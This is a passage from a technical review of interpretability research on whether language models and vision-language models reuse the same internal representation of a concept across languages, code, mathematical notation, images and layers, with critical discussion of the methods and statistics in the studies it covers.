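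A simpler version of their conclusion is that the model accumulates information about the topic. By the last sentence of a paragraph about volcanoes, attention could have added information about volcanoes to the activation at almost every token. The French version would share this information, but an unrelated paragraph would not. Comparing the original paragraph with a different one about volcanoes would separate the topic from the meaning of the sentence. The test also doesn't measure the contribution of larger sets of latents to the original trend.

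### Do models work through English?

Most large language models learn mainly from English text, so another possibility is that a model translates every input into English, finds the answer in English and translates it back. The state that recurs across languages would then be an English one.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for an English intermediate step in Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English. They used the logit lens, which takes the activation $h^{(\ell)}$ from a middle layer and treats it as though it came from the last one:

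$$P^{(\ell)}(\text{next token}) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(U h^{(\ell)}\right).$$

$U$ is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token. In one prompt, the model had to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese ("花"). In the first half of the layers, neither "花" nor the English "flower" had a noticeable probability. The probability of "flower" then rose sharply, and "花" overtook it only near the final layer, although neither the question nor the answer was in English.

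Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's middle layers use an abstract concept space closer to English words than to words in other languages. They prefer this explanation to the idea that the model translates into English.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the stronger claim in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models select the main content of a sentence in an English-centered space. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared first. In Mandarin, it did for 41% of words in Aya 23 35B, which had the most multilingual training, and 71% in Gemma 2 27B. English equivalents often appeared first for nouns and verbs, but in Aya and Llama 3.1 70B they mostly did not for words like "the" and "of".

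Schut and colleagues also tried to push the models toward a topic by adding a steering vector, such as the activation for "love" minus the activation for "hate". Vectors from English text worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. The researchers argue that vectors from every language would work about equally well if the concept space were universal. But a model that performs best in English might give the cleanest vectors for English text even if the space is shared.

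Another of their experiments supports shared representations more directly. They mixed the activations for the same question about a capital city asked in two languages, and accuracy stayed between the levels for the two languages. The mixture mainly changed the language of the answer, so the fact seems to have much the same representation in both.

The logit lens is a questionable basis for claiming that a model thinks in English. Shani and Basirat (2025) point out in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models* that the matrix $U$ is trained to decode only the final layer. The lens also expresses every activation as tokens, so if an activation represents flowers in no particular language, the lens will still rank some language's word first.

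Shani and Basirat instead modeled each language as a cloud of activations at each layer and asked which language's cloud each token most likely came from. They tested two smaller models, mGPT and BLOOM, on 100 parallel sentences in nine languages. Even in the middle layers, where the clouds overlapped most, fewer than 5% of another language's tokens fell into the English cloud. The tokens that most strongly resembled another language were mainly punctuation and names. The French and English nouns among them were mostly related or borrowed words, such as "club".

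Their average dominance score is about 0.1, which they interpret as each language dominating only 10% of the other languages' tokens. But with nine languages, a layer that kept no information about language would give each of them a score of 1/9, or 0.11. A score near 0.1 therefore does not distinguish weak dominance from complete sharing. The small share of tokens in the English cloud is better evidence against processing other languages through English. The representation of content could still be biased toward English, since a separate signal for French could keep a French token in the French cloud. Only about 30% of BLOOM's training text was English, so the result may not apply to Llama 2.

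Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used a shared representation with English as its default output. The latents for largeness were active in all three languages, but they often had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big". French and Chinese answers depended more on additional latents for producing words in those languages. This could explain the logit lens results without any internal translation, because an activation for "flower" would decode as the English word until later layers had added enough information about the target language.

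Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether sharing depends on English by training their own models. Their training text contained English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with the English share ranging from 90% down to an equal 20%. They trained another model on the other four languages only. For each latent $f$ of a cross-layer transcoder, they then calculated how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

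$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\log p_l(f).$$

Here $p_l(f)$ is the share of the latent's activity that occurs in language $l$. A latent active only in French scores 0, one split evenly between French and German scores 0.43, and one active equally in all five languages scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again toward the output, whatever the mixture. The model without English showed the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so a shared middle region can form without English. Models with four layers did not show the pattern, so it may need a certain depth. Harrasse and colleagues call it an architectural property, but the models they tested are too similar in design to support so strong a conclusion.

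The score also doesn't show what a latent responds to. A latent that is active on commas in every language scores 1, as would a perfect latent for smallness. The researchers' attribution graphs address this for some prompts, showing multilingual groups of latents with related meanings in the middle layers. In the last layers, a few latents that were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language helped determine the output language. Replacing them with the latents for another language made words in that language much more likely, but getting exactly the right word usually took further adjustments.

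As the share of English in the training text rose, the overlap between the language-specific latents of other languages and those of English grew from 77% to 84%. So a shared space can form without English and still move toward English when English dominates the training text. Findings also differ somewhat on where sharing occurs. *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations*, a study of Gemma 2 2B, found that shared latents dominate the early layers and that the middle layers contain both shared and language-specific ones.

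The most recent experiment, in *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026), used activation patching, the method Dumas and colleagues had used to separate language from content. Qian and Scherrer took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the activation at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt, one layer at a time. In some runs the copied activation came from the same sentence, and in others from a different one.

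In Gemma 3 4B, copying activations from prompts that asked for English began to switch the output to English at layers 15 and 16. Activations from a different sentence worked just as well, so at this depth they supplied the language but no particular content. The sentence began to matter at layer 17. When both prompts asked for the same target language, activations from the same sentence improved the translation, and those from another sentence made it worse. On a four-choice reading test, copying from the same question in a better-known language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying from a different question left accuracy near chance.

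Activations from prompts that asked for some other target languages changed the output language only at around layer 24, and rarely. For example, activations from prompts that asked for Swedish changed at most 12% of outputs from Norwegian to Swedish. The order of English, then content, then the specific target language was the same in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, though the first two stages were less distinct in Llama.

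Qian and Scherrer describe the early signal as a default to English. But the activations that produced it came from prompts that explicitly requested English, so the patching shows that English is easy to impose at those layers, and doesn't quite show that the model starts there. They also changed only the last token, so the model may have worked out the content earlier at other positions, and layer 17 may be where it becomes available for the answer.

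A shared representation that is easiest to output in English fits these results better than literal translation into English and back. How close that representation is to English probably depends on the model and its training text.

### Code and mathematical notation

Natural languages resemble one another in many ways, so code and mathematics are a harder test. *Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) introduced TriForm, a set of 324 short texts. The texts cover 18 concepts from arithmetic, logic, relations, causation and space, such as finding a greatest common divisor or recognizing a confounding variable. Each concept has three instances, each written in six forms: English, French, Chinese, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps.

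One of the concepts is modus ponens, the rule for inferring $Q$ from $P$ and "if $P$ then $Q$". The English example is an inference from rain to the ground being wet. In mathematical notation the rule is $P \to Q,\ P \vdash Q$, and in Python it is `def modus_ponens(p, q): return q if p else None`. Yuan and Su describe the forms as exactly equivalent in meaning, but the Python version doesn't mention rain or reach a conclusion. It also contains the rule's English name, which could help a model connect it to other texts about logic.

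The researchers recorded the last token's activation at every layer of five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used RSA to compare the distances between activations with two templates. In one, texts are similar only if they share a concept, and in the other, only if they share a form. Depending on the model, the highest correlation at any layer was between 0.10 and 0.20 for the concept template and between 0.43 and 0.53 for the form template.

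Form clearly has more influence on the overall arrangement, although these numbers exaggerate the gap. If a share $p$ of all pairs match in a template with only two values, the highest possible rank correlation is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

In TriForm, 5.3% of pairs share a concept and 16.4% share a form, so the maximum is about 0.39 for concept and 0.64 for form. The models reached 26% to 52% of the concept maximum and 67% to 82% of the form maximum.

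Yuan and Su found more evidence of recurrence with linear probes. They trained each probe to identify a concept in one form and tested it in another. Average accuracy ranged from 33% in GPT-2 XL to 60% in Mistral 7B, compared with 5.6% by chance. This is their best evidence because the probe has to use something that both forms share. That could be the concept itself or a related word or symbol, such as the function name in the Python example.

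They also report CKA scores of 0.73 to 0.87 between forms, but give no baseline. With only 54 texts per form and at least 1,600 dimensions, even unrelated activations could score that high.

### Ten dimensions for the concept

Even if form dominates the full activation, a small part of the activation might still encode only the concept. To find that part, Yuan and Su averaged the activations for each of 18 concepts over all forms and instances. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to these averages and kept ten directions. Projecting the activations onto these ten directions raised the correlation with the concept template to between 0.32 and 0.37, close to the maximum of 0.39, and lowered the correlation with form to 0.12 or less. The accuracy of cross-form probes rose to between 53% and 72%.

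Much of this follows from how the researchers chose the directions. They used the concept labels to find directions that separate these 18 concepts, and averaging over the forms cancels most differences between the forms. A fairer test is whether the directions also separate concepts that were not used to choose them. With nine concepts held out, the correlation was still at least 0.28 and probe accuracy at least 29%.

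Yuan and Su compare those figures with the full-space correlations of 0.10 to 0.20 and with 5.6% chance accuracy, but nine concepts are an easier test than 18. The maximum correlation rises to 0.53, and chance accuracy is 11% if the probe chooses among only nine concepts. The directions seem to generalize, though less well than the comparison suggests.

To test whether the model uses the ten directions, the researchers patched activations between forms. They paired each target text with a source text that expressed the same concept in another form, then copied only the part of the source's activation along the ten directions into the target's. They counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens were the same with and without patching.

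| What the researchers replaced | Share of top ten tokens that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| Ten random directions | about 99% |
| The ten concept directions | 90–96% |
| The ten directions with the most variation | 60–74% |
| The whole activation | 44–56% |

Yuan and Su's measurement can't support their conclusion that the ten concept directions are causally sufficient for reasoning across forms. Leaving the activation unchanged would score 100%, and replacing ten random directions scores very close to that. A score of 90% to 96% could mean that the source and target contain the same concept information, or that the ten directions have little effect on the next token.

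The researchers recognize that the random replacement is almost no intervention, and argue that the concept directions are different because removing them changes the output. Removing them changed next-token probabilities only modestly, with a KL divergence between 0.05 and 0.43, compared with 0.70 to 2.02 for removing five directions associated with form. The model's output therefore depends somewhat on the concept directions, but this falls well short of showing that they are enough for it to reason.

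Another problem is that, for all five models, the reported 95% confidence interval for the concept directions excludes the average it is supposed to describe. For GPT-2 XL, the average is 0.904 and the interval runs from 0.82 to 0.89. An interval from resampling the same measurements should normally contain their average, so the interval and the average probably come from different measurements, or one of them is wrong.

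When Yuan and Su inserted a whole activation from English into a mathematical text, 65% to 73% of the top tokens stayed the same, averaged over layers. For code, only 16% to 22% did. They attribute this gap to the difference between describing a piece of reasoning and giving a procedure for it. Their result for Chinese counts against that explanation, because Chinese prose describes the reasoning just as English prose does, yet only 27% to 50% of the top tokens stayed the same.

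The model's next-token predictions may be a simpler cause. TriForm texts usually include their conclusion, so the model predicts what tends to follow a finished text rather than the answer to a problem. That may be more Chinese after Chinese and more code after code. An English activation could disrupt those predictions even if the model represented the concept identically in every form.

The causal test would be much more informative if the source and target texts were about different concepts. The researchers could take the ten coordinates for modus ponens from an English text and insert them into a mathematical text about set intersection, with both texts ending before the answer. If the directions encode the concept, the model's answer should move toward modus ponens. If the output hardly changes, as it did when the concepts matched, then the high scores in the table reflect how little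 those directions affect the next token.

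## Recurrence across text and images

Most photographs contain no words, unlike the Python version of modus ponens, which still contained the rule's English name. The kind of model determines what would count as the same state for an image and a text, and people often cite a result about one kind as though it applied to another.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the three parts that a language model usually has if it also takes images. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, a connector converts these into the format of the language model's activations, and the language model processes the resulting "visual tokens" in the same layers as the text. In such a model, recurrence would mean that the same direction appears in the residual stream at a patch showing a bridge and at the word "bridge".

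A dual encoder such as CLIP has one network for images and another for captions. Each produces a single vector, called an embedding, for the whole input, rather than text. Training pulls the embeddings of matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart, so we should expect an image's embedding to be near its caption's. Recurrence would mean, more specifically, that both networks use the same direction to represent a concept such as bridges.

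One can also give a language model a drawing as text, either in keyboard characters (ASCII art) or in SVG, a code that describes shapes by their coordinates. The model receives only ordinary tokens, so any recurrence is across notations, as with Python, except that the meaning depends on how the shapes are arranged.

### Text latents that respond to images

The best-known result comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that accepts images as well as text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. One latent activated most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also activated on images of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text.

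Training the SAE on text alone has the same advantage as training a probe on English and testing it on French, because in both cases the match must come from the model's own activations. But an SAE trained on text can describe an image's activation only with features learned from text. The result shows that part of the image's activation lies along the text direction, and the rest could still be specific to images.

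The most convincing check started from an image instead of a latent. Some latents were strongly active on many images regardless of content, so the researchers excluded every latent active on a picture of Taylor Swift. Of the remaining latents, the most active on a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge was the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The next two responded to text about San Francisco, including its phone numbers, and the fourth to descriptions of landmarks and nature trails. However, the researchers used only one control image, and it had almost nothing in common with the picture of the bridge. A picture of another red suspension bridge would have been a harder test.

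In a more abstract example, a latent for software backdoors was active on images of hidden cameras and of jewelry with a concealed USB drive. It was also active on advertisements for keyloggers, which may well contain printed words.

This evidence comes from selected examples. Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge latent and three others for detailed study because they were easy to interpret, and they say these four are not representative. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations of each latent fitted its description, but those activations came from the text dataset. They report no figure for how many latents respond to matching images, or for how reliably the bridge latent responds to pictures of the bridge, and they say they had difficulty measuring sensitivity even for text. Their steering experiments also used text. When they set the bridge latent to ten times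 its highest observed value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This shows that the latent can change what the model says in a conversation, but not that the model uses it in the same way when processing a picture.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, turned the idea of a shared space into a condition that researchers can test on many pairs. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience on which one brain region integrates information from the separate senses. Let $M(w)$ be the activation for an input $w$ at some layer, usually read at the last token. If $w'$ has the same meaning in another form, and $u$ is an unrelated input in that other form, the hypothesis predicts

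$$\text{sim}\left(M(w), M(w')\right) > \text{sim}\left(M(w), M(u)\right),$$

where sim is cosine similarity. The unrelated-pair baseline is thus part of the definition.

The hypothesis also predicts that if one type of data dominated a model's training, middle-layer activations will be closer to tokens of that type than to tokens of the input's type. Wu and colleagues test this with the logit lens, so the earlier doubts about that method apply. They found that in Baichuan 2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, middle-layer activations were closer to Chinese tokens even when the input was English. The effect therefore seems to depend on the dominant training data, not on English in particular.

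For most kinds of input, matching pairs were more similar than the baseline in the middle or early layers. "5+3" was closer to "two plus six" than to English expressions with a different value, so similar number words can't fully explain the match. The strictest test paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a logical notation for who did what. The researchers then swapped the two names in the notation, which reverses the sale but keeps the same vocabulary. In the Llama models, activations for the sentence were closer to those for the correct notation than to those for the swapped version, but BLOOM did little better than chance.

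The image test had no control of this quality. Wu and colleagues tested two multimodal language models, LLaVA 7B and Chameleon 7B, on 1,000 captioned photographs. On average, the activations for a photograph were closer to those for its own caption than to those for other captions. Neither model's training had explicitly rewarded this similarity, so the result is more informative than it would be for CLIP. But most of the other captions were probably about a different topic, so a state for "outdoor sports" would pass as easily as one for surfboards. The test also required no minimum difference. Similarities of 0.21 and 0.20 would satisfy it, and so would activations mostly specific to one medium with a small shared part.

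In another test, the researchers gave LLaVA images of a single color and applied the logit lens to each patch. In the best layers, the color's name was the closest token in the whole vocabulary for just over 20% of patches.

They also tested the shared space by changing it and observing the output. For sums such as "4=1+3", they added an English-derived vector meant to turn the 3 into a 2. For over 90% of sums at the best setting, the model wrote the smaller number and then appended "+1" to make the equation correct. It had therefore used the new number in the rest of the calculation. A similar change based on the words "start" and "end" turned Python's `range(end)` into `range(0, end)` in up to 67% of cases.

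Wu and colleagues showed Chameleon two colors in one picture. At the patches of one color, they replaced the activation with the output vector for a new color word minus the vector for the old one, and then asked the model which two colors were in the picture. Using two colors was a good precaution, since an intervention that only made the model more likely to say "blue" would have affected both answers. They report that their interventions reliably changed the output as intended. However, the model may instead have found the equivalent of a written word at the patch's position and repeated it. This would show that later layers can use a word's state in place of a patch's, but not that the patch's original state was similar.

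### Image patches in newer models

Training an SAE on both images and text avoids the limits of a text dictionary but creates new problems. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained one SAE on text and image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Latents at layer 15 averaged 0.869 for text but 0.492 for images on a score for whether a latent responds to a single concept. A latent for park benches, for example, might also be active on the grass around them.

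The researchers then divided each image into regions and trained the SAE to keep each latent mostly within one of them. The share of latents with matching descriptions for images and text rose by 4.3% at layer 5. The improvement is small, and the way they measured agreement favors it. They kept the image examples in which a latent was strongly active and confined to a coherent region, so scattered activations affected the description less. The same model also wrote the captions and described the image regions, so its wording habits could make the two agree more often.

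The SAE's training data also matters, since researchers who train on text tokens alone will tend to find that a multimodal model has kept more of its old concepts than those who include visual tokens. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) started with a dictionary from a text-only language model and continued training it on a multimodal version of that model. Dictionaries trained only on the text tokens stayed closest to the original. When the training included visual tokens, the directions in the early layers rotated more, because the connector's output differs from the activations that text produces there.

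### Drawings made of text

In a post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on smiley faces drawn in ASCII and SVG, after removing any comments that named the parts. One latent was active on the eyes in both drawings and on descriptions of eyes in several languages.

This latent's response to a symbol depends on its context. It activated on an "@" below the top of an ASCII head but not on an "@" alone. In SVG, it activated on a small circle only after a larger circle had established the face, and moving the code for the eyes above the code for the face removed the activation. These controls are useful because the tokens stay the same while their role in the drawing changes.

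The latents depend more on what the model can infer from the code so far than on the finished picture. In a human artist's drawing of a dog, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose latent was active. Moving the nose code after the eye code activated one. In another dog drawing, the researchers moved the curves of the mouth away from the eyes, and a mouth latent in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was then most active on the dog's red collar.

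The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.5 to draw a face in the style of an example. Suppressing a latent that promotes the word "smile" produced a frown, and suppressing it less produced a straight mouth. Latents that promote a word worked better for steering than latents that respond to the thing itself. A concept may therefore recur through different latents when a model recognizes it than when the model produces it. The researchers ask readers to treat the post's results like preliminary ones shared at a lab meeting, and they give examples but don't report how often such latents occur.

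### One modality per latent in dual encoders

Results from dual encoders seem to contradict those from Claude 3 Sonnet. Although training pulls each image and its caption together, images and captions occupy separate regions of the shared embedding space, which researchers call the modality gap. In SAEs trained on these embeddings, the same concept also activates one latent for images and another for text.

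Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, measured the split in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. If $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, its modality score is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}.$$

Each latent has a score from 0 (active only on text) to 1 (active only on images), with 0.5 meaning it is used equally for both. Most latents in all four models scored near 0 or 1. Weighting latents by how active they were made this pattern stronger, so the latents that account for most of the activity are nearly all specific to one modality.

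Papadimitriou and colleagues tried to use each latent's direction to separate images from text, and for many latents this worked hardly better than chance. The SAE's cutoff can explain how such a latent is still active for only one modality. Suppose photographs of dogs score 0.31 along some direction, captions about dogs score 0.28, and a latent needs 0.30 to be active. The latent will respond only to the photographs, even though the captions score nearly as high. As with the paraphrases that narrowly missed a TopK cutoff, comparing only which latents are active exaggerates a small difference.

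The researchers therefore looked for pairs of latents that connect the modalities. Their bridge score is high when an image latent and a text latent are active on matching inputs and point in similar directions. For instance, an image latent for surfboards was connected to a group of related text latents.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that images and text represent the same concept along different directions. They trained separate SAEs on image and text embeddings, then found the image latent and the text latent that best distinguished each of 65 object categories that people had labeled in photographs. The average cosine distance between the two directions was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the two are related but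 far from identical. Directions from independently trained SAEs for the same modality were closer together, so retraining alone doesn't explain the distance.

Some of the distance may come from differences in content. Photographs of elephants usually show grass and sky, which many captions leave out. An image latent that distinguishes elephant photographs could partly track this background, and its direction would then differ from the caption latent's even if both networks represented elephants identically.

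### Why reconstruction splits a concept in two

If a concept has different directions in image and text embeddings, training an SAE only to reconstruct embeddings can favor using two latents for it. Let $\phi$ and $\psi$ be the unit vectors for the elephant concept in image and text embeddings, with cosine similarity $\rho$. The concept at strength $z$ adds $z\phi$ to an image's embedding and $z\psi$ to a caption's.

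With one latent for $\phi$ and another for $\psi$, the SAE can reconstruct both exactly. With a single shared latent, the best it can do is to use the direction halfway between them. That leaves an average squared error of

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]$$

for each modality. At the average similarity of 0.489, the shared latent would lose about 26% of the squared length. Each input activates one latent either way, so the pressure to keep few latents active does nothing to discourage the split.

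Lee, Kwon and colleagues prove this for $n$ concepts, assuming that concepts rarely occur together and that the SAE has at least $2n$ latents. If it has fewer, some directions have to share a latent, and the SAE tends to merge the closest ones. It could merge photographs of elephants with photographs of rhinoceroses before merging either with its captions.

Rewarding the SAE for using the same latents on matching pairs changes this. For a single concept and one common form of the reward, two latents remain the best solution until the weight of the reward exceeds

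$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}.$$

Above this value, which is about 0.69 when $\rho$ is 0.489, one shared latent is best despite the reconstruction error. An SAE trained this way can therefore use one latent for two different directions.

### Shared latents with an energy-matching assumption

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, used a reward of this form and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They assume that a concept shared by images and text has the same average energy, or squared activation, in both:

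$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_k^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_k^2].$$

Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same embeddings about equally well, and the assumption is a way to choose between them. During training, the researchers gave a small reward (weight around $10^{-4}$) for overlap between an image's latents and its caption's latents. They call the result an aligned SAE.

They first tried it on artificial data with known directions. When the image and text directions for shared concepts were identical, the standard SAE recovered the pattern of latent use with a matching accuracy of only 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the aligned SAE. When the directions differed, both scored about 0.82, so the reward did not seem to produce false shared concepts. A standard SAE can therefore miss shared directions, and the split that Papadimitriou and colleagues found does not prove that a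 model has separate directions for images and text.

On six real dual encoders, the aligned SAE reconstructed embeddings almost as well as the standard one. Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that a sparse set of shared latents carries the entire signal that matches images with captions, and that latents specific to one modality explain the modality gap. When they removed those modality-specific latents, the separate regions for images and text nearly merged. Retrieval (finding the right caption for an image or the reverse) hardly changed in five of the six models, where recall differed by at most 0.021. In the smaller CLIP model, it differed by 0.125.

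"Entire" is a little too strong. The ratio of alignment from shared latents to alignment from the other latents ranged from 1.5 in SigLIP 2 to 16.6 in the larger OpenCLIP model. If those two parts make up the whole, the shared latents account for between 60% and 94% of it. This measure also depends on latents being active together on matching pairs, which the training rewarded, so some of its increase over the standard SAE comes directly from the training objective. Removing latents is a more independent test, although it used the SAE's reconstructions, which left out about 16% of the variance for the smaller CLIP model.

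The encoder may matter as much as the reward. Dhimoïla and colleagues used a matching pursuit SAE, which Costa, Fel and colleagues introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). It chooses the latent that best fits the embedding, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. A TopK SAE instead scores all its latents against the full embedding. If every image embedding contains a large component that only marks it as an image, a matching pursuit SAE can subtract that component early, and what remains may look much more like the caption's embedding. Costa and colleagues reported that matching pursuit SAEs found structure shared between modalities even without the reward.

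### What would settle the disagreement

The two descriptions are more compatible than they look. Any pair of directions can be rewritten as

$$\phi = \frac{\phi+\psi}{2} + \frac{\phi-\psi}{2}, \qquad \psi = \frac{\phi+\psi}{2} - \frac{\phi-\psi}{2}.$$

An SAE could use one latent for the common part, $(\phi+\psi)/2$, and one more in each modality for the remainder. This reconstructs both directions exactly, but each input needs two active latents instead of one. For the same embeddings, a training objective that rewards using few active latents will favor separate latents for images and text, while one that rewards overlap will favor the shared latent.

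Deleting the remainders would leave the image and the caption with the same vector for elephants. The modality gap would then shrink and retrieval could survive even if the image and text directions were 61 degrees apart, so the removal experiment can't distinguish between the two accounts.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues compared several methods on CLIP. The table shows the average reconstruction error and how often a correct caption came first when they ranked captions by how similar their latents were to an image's latents.

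| Method | Reconstruction error | Correct caption first |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1% |
| One SAE with the reward for overlap | 0.091 | 4.7% |
| Separate SAEs | 0.089 | 0.0% |
| Separate SAEs, latents matched afterward | 0.089 | 16.0% |

The reward did not help in this test, although its results varied enough between runs that it may not have hurt either. The best method trained two SAEs and paired their latents by how often they were active on matching inputs. It shows that image and text concepts correspond closely, but it supplies the correspondence from outside the model. Similar matching would work even if the model stored every concept along unrelated directions in the two modalities, so a high score here is no more evidence of recurrence than a high CKA.

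Whether a concept has one direction or two depends on whether the difference $\phi - \psi$ is the same for every concept. If photographs and captions of elephants, clocks and pizzas all differ by the same vector, that vector marks the medium, and subtracting it leaves one direction per concept. If the difference varies by concept, each concept has separate directions for images and text. Lee, Kwon and colleagues argue that a modality gap implies different directions, but their model of embeddings includes only concepts shared by an image and its caption, so it can't represent a constant marker. Dhimoïla and colleagues found a few very active latents that behave like such markers. They also found that giving images and captions the same average embedding still left the two groups well separated, so a constant vector can't explain the whole difference.

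Researchers could test this without an SAE. After subtracting each modality's average embedding, they could estimate the elephant direction in images by taking the average for photographs with elephants and subtracting the average for photographs without them. They could then do the same for captions and compare the two directions. Estimating the image direction separately from two halves of the elephant photographs would show how much it varies by chance, and comparing it with the giraffe direction from captions would show how much similarity to expect between related animals. Using captions that describe the whole scene would reduce the problem of the missing grass. Researchers could also train an aligned SAE on images with shuffled captions, because any shared latents it still found would have come from the reward.

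## Following a concept through the layers

In a dual encoder, only training makes an image and its caption similar. Between two layers of a language model, the design itself produces similarity, because each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves the rest in place. If $u^{(\ell+1)}$ is everything that attention and the MLP add at layer $\ell+1$, then

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + u^{(\ell+1)}.$$

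Suppose the activation at the token "small" has length 10 after layer 10, and every later layer adds a random vector of length 3 at right angles to everything already there. These additions have nothing to do with smallness. After $n$ more layers, the cosine similarity with layer 10 is $10/\sqrt{100+9n}$:

| Layers later | Cosine similarity with layer 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.73 |
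| 20 | 0.60 |

Two unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine similarity close to 0. The similarity here is 0.96 only because each addition is short compared with what was already in the stream. The original vector keeps its full length of 10 at every layer, but its share of the stream's squared length falls to 36% after 20 layers.

Similarity between adjacent layers is therefore not independent evidence that a concept has recurred. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) measured this similarity over 10 million tokens, after subtracting each layer's average activation, and found that it was higher in larger models. This may be because larger models make smaller changes at each layer. A suitable baseline would take a token's activation and add the layer's update for a different token. Any similarity beyond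 that baseline must come from how the layer treats the original token's content.

### Matching latents by direction

Researchers who train a separate SAE at each layer have to work out which latents correspond, because the numbering is arbitrary. The simplest method compares decoder directions. If $d_i^{A}$ is the direction of latent $i$ at layer $A$, scaled to length 1, its match at layer $B$ is

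$$j^{*}(i) = \arg\max_j \; d_i^{A} \cdot d_j^{B}.$$

Two latents count as the same feature if they point in nearly the same direction. This comparison requires only the weights of the two SAEs and no text, but it assumes that the model uses the same direction for a concept at both layers.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced a stricter method called SAE Match, which pairs all the latents of two layers one to one. It chooses the pairing with the smallest total squared distance between the matched weights. For two directions of length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos$, so this would amount to maximizing the total cosine similarity. But SAE Match first multiplies each decoder direction by its latent's activation threshold $\theta$ and divides the encoder weights by the same number, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged. The squared distance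 between two decoder vectors becomes

$$\theta_A^2 + \theta_B^2 - 2\,\theta_A\theta_B\cos(d^A, d^B).$$

Two latents count as the same feature only if they have similar thresholds as well as similar directions. The researchers added the threshold requirement because activation vectors get longer with depth, and the thresholds grow with them.

Balagansky and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 by asking a language model whether the automatic descriptions of matched latents had the same meaning. Almost none did in the early layers, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. They mainly attribute this to the early SAEs, which differ a lot in how many latents they activate. Training alone would probably cause some mismatch too, since two SAEs trained on the same layer don't learn the same dictionary. The one-to-one rule also gives every latent a partner, even if the other layer has nothing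 like it, so researchers need to check the distance between two matched latents before calling them the same.

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) introduced feature flow, which drops the one-to-one rule and works backward through the layers. For each latent in the residual stream after a layer, the researchers look for the most similar direction in each of three places: the residual stream before that layer, the layer's attention output and its MLP output. These matches suggest where the latent came from.

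| Similar latent before the layer? | Similar latent in the attention or MLP output? | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Carried over from the previous layer |
| Yes | Yes | Carried over and processed |
| No | Yes | Created at this layer |
| No | No | Cosine similarity can't explain it |

Repeating the search layer by layer gives a chain back to the start of the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the origins of latents in layers 0 to 5 were mostly unclear. After about layer 18, fewer new latents appeared, and most latents came from earlier layers.

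To test the matches, Laptev and colleagues removed a latent's supposed predecessor from the activation and checked whether the latent became inactive. Removing the closest match in the residual stream worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest. This test is only partly independent of the matching, because if two latents have nearly the same direction, subtracting that direction before a layer will lower the later latent's activation unless the layer restores it. The experiment confirms that the direction persists, which the update equation already predicts, but it doesn't test whether the two latents have the same meaning.

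### Where decoder cosine fails

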